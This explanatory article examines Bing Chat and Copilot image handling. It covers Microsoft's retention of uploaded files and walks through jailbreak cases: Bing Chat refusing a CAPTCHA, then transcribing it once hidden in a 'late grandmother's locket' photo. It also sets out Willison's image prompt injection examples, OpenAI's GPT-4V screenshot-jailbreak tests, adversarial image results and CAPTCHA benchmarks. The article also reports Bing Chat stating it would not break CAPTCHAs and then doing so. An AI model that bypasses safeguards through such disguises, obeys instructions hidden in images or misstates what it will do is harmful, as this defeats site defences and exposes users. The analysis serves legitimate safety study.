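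Microsoft still blurs faces for a different purpose, to remove identifying information from pictures before training AI models on them. Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024) reported this practice in November 2024, and it was still in the FAQ in August 2026. Blurring a picture before training does not hide the face from the model that answers the user's question.

The rules for uploaded files also became less protective. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that it deleted files shared with Copilot within 30 days and did not use them to train Copilot's generative models, whatever a user's privacy settings. Under the 2026 FAQ, it could keep uploaded images and other files for up to 18 months and use them for training unless the user opted out. It excluded some groups from training, including users under 18 and people who were not signed in. Users could delete their conversations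 before the 18 months ended.

Microsoft's 2026 documents give different periods for how long it keeps images. The FAQ says 18 months for an uploaded image, but the description of Copilot's safeguards says Microsoft deletes all images within 30 days after a conversation ends. The 30-day limit may apply only to Copilot Vision, a feature for asking about what is on a screen or in front of a camera, because it appears in a passage about that feature. Even then, it would differ from the FAQ, which says Microsoft does not store Vision's screenshots and camera images after a session ends.

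## CAPTCHAs, jailbreaks and altered images

Bing Chat's safeguard for CAPTCHAs was weaker than its face blurring. The chatbot could read the puzzle but was supposed to refuse to solve it, so a user who disguised the puzzle could still get an answer.

### Why a chatbot should refuse

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea as economic, in that the task should take a person little effort but be expensive to do with software. Someone who wants one email account loses a few seconds, while someone who wants ten thousand has to pay people to solve the puzzles or build a program that can.

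Without CAPTCHAs, programs can create fake accounts, copy protected content, send spam through web forms and abuse promotions, according to *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026). The classic CAPTCHA shows distorted letters. GPT-4V could already read signs, menus and screenshots, so anyone who could upload a picture could ask it to try to read those letters too.

OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-4V that a powerful, easily available CAPTCHA breaker could help people bypass websites' defences against bots and let AI systems use services intended for humans. Microsoft, which was offering the model free of charge, had good reason to want it to refuse to solve CAPTCHAs. Its search engine depends on other companies' websites, and it has free accounts of its own to protect.

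### Kapoor's CAPTCHA and Shiryaev's locket

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, had image input during the flight and uploaded a CAPTCHA made of two words. Bing Chat transcribed them and added a remark about what CAPTCHAs are for. Kapoor (@sayashk, 2023) wrote on Twitter that the new Bing could break CAPTCHAs "despite saying it won't". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm, keeps his posts as *Report 3169*. Its entry on the case, *Bing Chat Solved CAPTCHAs with Image Analysis Feature Despite Safeguards*, is dated 22 June 2023.

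The next day, Kapoor no longer had image input. He thought Microsoft had either stopped the whole trial or removed his access, and complained that removing his access would discourage people from looking for problems. Microsoft probably had not stopped the trial, since Parakhin was still reporting on its progress around the same time. But Kapoor's access could have ended for a reason unrelated to his post, such as a change in which accounts were in the trial.

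By the autumn, Bing Chat was refusing to read CAPTCHAs. When Denis Shiryaev, a user of X (formerly Twitter), uploaded a plain one, Bing Chat replied that it could not read the text because the picture was a CAPTCHA. Shiryaev then put the same CAPTCHA inside a photo of an open locket and presented it as a private inscription from his late grandmother. Bing Chat replied with condolences and transcribed the characters. Neowin (2023) dates his post to 1 October.

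Someone probably added the refusal between June and October, but this is an inference from two people's screenshots of different CAPTCHAs. A language model can also answer the same question differently on different days. OpenAI studied its alpha testers' requests that summer and used the results to refine its models and safeguards, which makes the inference more likely. Microsoft could also have added a rule to the metaprompt, its standing instructions to the model, parts of which it used to keep the system's behaviour in line with its AI principles.

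The refusal, whoever added it, had not removed Bing Chat's ability to read CAPTCHAs. Bing Chat told Shiryaev that it could not read the text, then read the same text when he placed it in the locket. The refusal depended on recognising the picture as a CAPTCHA and the request as an attempt to solve one. Shiryaev changed the picture and the story together, so we can't tell from his test which change mattered more.

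An appeal to pity was not necessary to make Bing Chat read a CAPTCHA. Inquirer Technology's *Bing Chat solves security puzzle for dead grandma's request* (2023) suggested that the chatbot had seemed to show sympathy. Three weeks later, Windows Latest (2023) found that Bing Chat still refused CAPTCHAs presented as such but read ones disguised with stories that did not involve a death. A more likely explanation is that the story gave the letters an innocent meaning, so the model treated the request like any other request to read text.

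### Jailbreak or prompt injection

News reports called the locket trick a "visual prompt injection". But Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", said in comments that Inquirer Technology reproduced that it was a visual jailbreak, a way around the rules built into a model. A prompt injection is an attack on an application built on top of a model. It works because the application combines the developer's instructions with text from an untrusted source, and the model can't reliably tell them apart.

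Two weeks after the locket post, *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected examples of prompt injection through pictures. In the simplest, a user asked GPT-4V to describe an image that contained written instructions to stop describing it and say hello, and GPT-4V replied with a hello. Another picture looked blank to a person but contained faint text that changed the model's answer.

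The locket picture contained no instructions. Shiryaev himself asked Bing Chat for something Microsoft did not want him to have, and Bing Chat provided it. In a prompt injection, the user can be the victim. One of Willison's examples used a picture to send a user's private conversation to an outsider, which is much more serious than reading six letters.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection also need different solutions. A company can try to prevent jailbreaks by training a model to recognise more disguises. Preventing prompt injection would require the model to ignore instructions in a picture while still following the user's. Willison considered this very hard, because language models are "gullible" and their usefulness depends on following instructions.

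People still confused prompt injection with jailbreaking. In February 2024, Microsoft investigated disturbing replies from Copilot and said that users had deliberately tried to provoke them. Fortune (2024) called the technique "prompt injections", though by Willison's definition these were jailbreaks too. The following week, Willison (2024) published an essay titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*.

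### How much harm the trick could do

The locket case did very little harm by itself. Shiryaev had to edit the CAPTCHA into a photo and write a story, when he could have typed the six characters in a few seconds. The abuse that CAPTCHAs are meant to stop requires solving thousands of them cheaply and without a person involved, which neither he nor Kapoor attempted.

Kapoor pointed out that machine learning had been able to solve such CAPTCHAs for at least two decades, and cited a 2004 paper. In his view, CAPTCHAs stay useful only if their designers keep inventing new tasks after programs have solved the old ones. A determined spammer in 2023 therefore did not need Bing Chat, but someone with no technical skill could now use a free chatbot instead of building or buying a solver.

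*Bing Chat Exploited to Distribute Malware and Bypass CAPTCHA Safeguards*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, is inconsistent about whether the locket case caused harm. Its AI-generated labels class some news reports of the case as an "incident", meaning that harm occurred, and another as a "hazard", on the grounds that no actual harm had been reported. The "hazard" label fits the facts better.

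Microsoft had not publicly responded to the locket case in early October. Neowin wrote that there was no word on whether the company knew about the trick or planned to stop it, and Inquirer Technology reported no comment. Disguised CAPTCHAs still worked on 24 October, so any fix by then was incomplete. Responding to the other Copilot jailbreaks in February 2024, Microsoft told Fortune that it had strengthened its safety filters to help detect and block such prompts, but it did not mention CAPTCHAs.

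### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI's system card came out less than a week before Shiryaev's post. In it, OpenAI explained why it was worried about CAPTCHAs and said it had tested GPT-4V on public collections of them, but it gave no score. It also did not say how often the model refused to solve them, although it published refusal rates for requests to identify people or give illicit advice.

According to the card, OpenAI tested whether users could get around the rules by putting forbidden requests inside images. A company can scan typed text for signs of a known jailbreak, but that scan misses words that appear only in a picture. For the test, OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. It also tested requests in which a picture replaced a word, such as a photo of a knife in place of "kill", and used such examples to train the model to refuse.

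OpenAI then added a check outside the model. It extracts the text from each image with optical character recognition (OCR) and scores that text for harmful content. If someone uploads a picture of the words "How do I build a bomb?", the check can catch the question even if the model would have answered it. With the extra training and the system around the model, OpenAI reached its target of refusing 100% of a set of forbidden requests that it had converted to screenshots.

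That result is weak evidence about new tricks, because OpenAI started from requests it already knew it wanted the model to refuse. The OCR check would also have been little use against the locket, because the letters in a CAPTCHA are harmless and even a perfect reading would have given the check nothing to flag. CAPTCHA designers also distort letters to defeat OCR. To stop Shiryaev, a safeguard would have had to recognise the CAPTCHA inside the locket, which Bing Chat failed to do.

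### Pictures altered to mislead the model

People also saw a locket in Shiryaev's image. An adversarial image is harder to notice because someone alters a picture only slightly, so that a model misreads it but a person still sees what it shows. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, gave the same 100 altered images to several chatbots and asked for descriptions.

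A description counted as wrong only if it misidentified the main object, not if it got the colour, number or background wrong. Bing Chat, for example, described a panda's face as a cat's and a bald eagle as a cat and a dog. The table shows how many of the 100 images each system misdescribed and how many it rejected. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the errors as a share of the images the system accepted.

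| System | Misdescribed | Rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bard | 22 | 5 | 23% |
| Bing Chat | 26 | 30 | 37% |
| GPT-4V | 45 | 0 | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot (from the Chinese company Baidu) | 86 | 0 | 86% |

Bing Chat misdescribed only 2% of unaltered images and rejected 1%, so the alterations clearly caused most of its errors. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4V on 13 October, after OpenAI had started to offer it in ChatGPT. GPT-4V made no errors on unaltered images and rejected none.

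Bing Chat made 26 errors on the 100 images and GPT-4V made 45, but much of the gap comes from the images Bing Chat rejected. It turned away 30 because it detected noise in them, and it got 26 of the remaining 70 wrong, or about 37%. With so few images, the difference between 37% and 45% could easily be chance.

The 30 rejected images were probably not typical. If they were the most heavily distorted, Bing Chat could well have misdescribed 19 of them, which would have brought it to GPT-4V's total of 45 errors. The two tests also took place at different times, perhaps on different versions of the model, and Bing Chat added Microsoft's instructions and search results. The comparison therefore can't show that the model inside Bing Chat interpreted images more accurately than GPT-4V did on its own.

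Bing Chat protected users from some wrong answers by rejecting suspicious images, and it rejected only one of the unaltered ones. According to Dong and colleagues, GPT-4V tended to give vague descriptions of altered images where Bing Chat rejected them. A rejection is usually better than a confident error for someone who relies on the description, such as a blind user.

Safeguards outside a model can also fail on altered images. Bard used face detection to reject pictures of people. The same researchers got 4% to 38% of altered face photos past it, depending on the photo set and the strength of the alteration. They did not test Microsoft's blurring, which also relied on detecting faces.

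### CAPTCHAs in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have since become almost perfect at reading the kind of distorted-text CAPTCHA that Kapoor and Shiryaev used. When Song and colleagues tested eight models in 2026, four, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, read every distorted text correctly. Many websites had already switched to puzzles in which visitors drag a piece into place, click icons in the right order or rearrange tiles.

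Models did worse on these. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the best AI agents solved only about 40% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark of interactive CAPTCHAs, far below people. In the 2026 tests by Song and colleagues, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across ten types of puzzle on uncluttered pages, but scored only 55.5% when it had to click icons in order.

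Song and colleagues then accepted a correct answer only if the model's clicks and drags also matched the intended way of solving the puzzle. On the eight types of puzzle that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to about 24%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. The researchers wrote the checks themselves, so the scores may not carry over to commercial websites. Still, the results suggest that how a visitor solves a puzzle is better evidence of whether the visitor is human than the answer is.

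*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) reported that three commercial models solved between 49% and 69% of 4,000 interactive puzzles, compared with 94% for people. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 4, dated from 2025, so these were not the strongest models of the time. But stronger models can struggle too. The same month, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) described a case from an Anthropic security report in which a CAPTCHA stumped a bot. According to an account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the bot was a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricted access to it. It had to pick the shape that did not match the others, and it went over the same images for so long that the challenge expired.

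OpenAI still tries to keep its models from solving CAPTCHAs. As of October 2026, it says in its developer guide that its system blocks people from submitting them "for safety reasons". But GPT-5.4 was one of the four models that read every distorted text in tests by Song and colleagues earlier that year, so the block either did not apply to those tests or did not recognise the puzzles.
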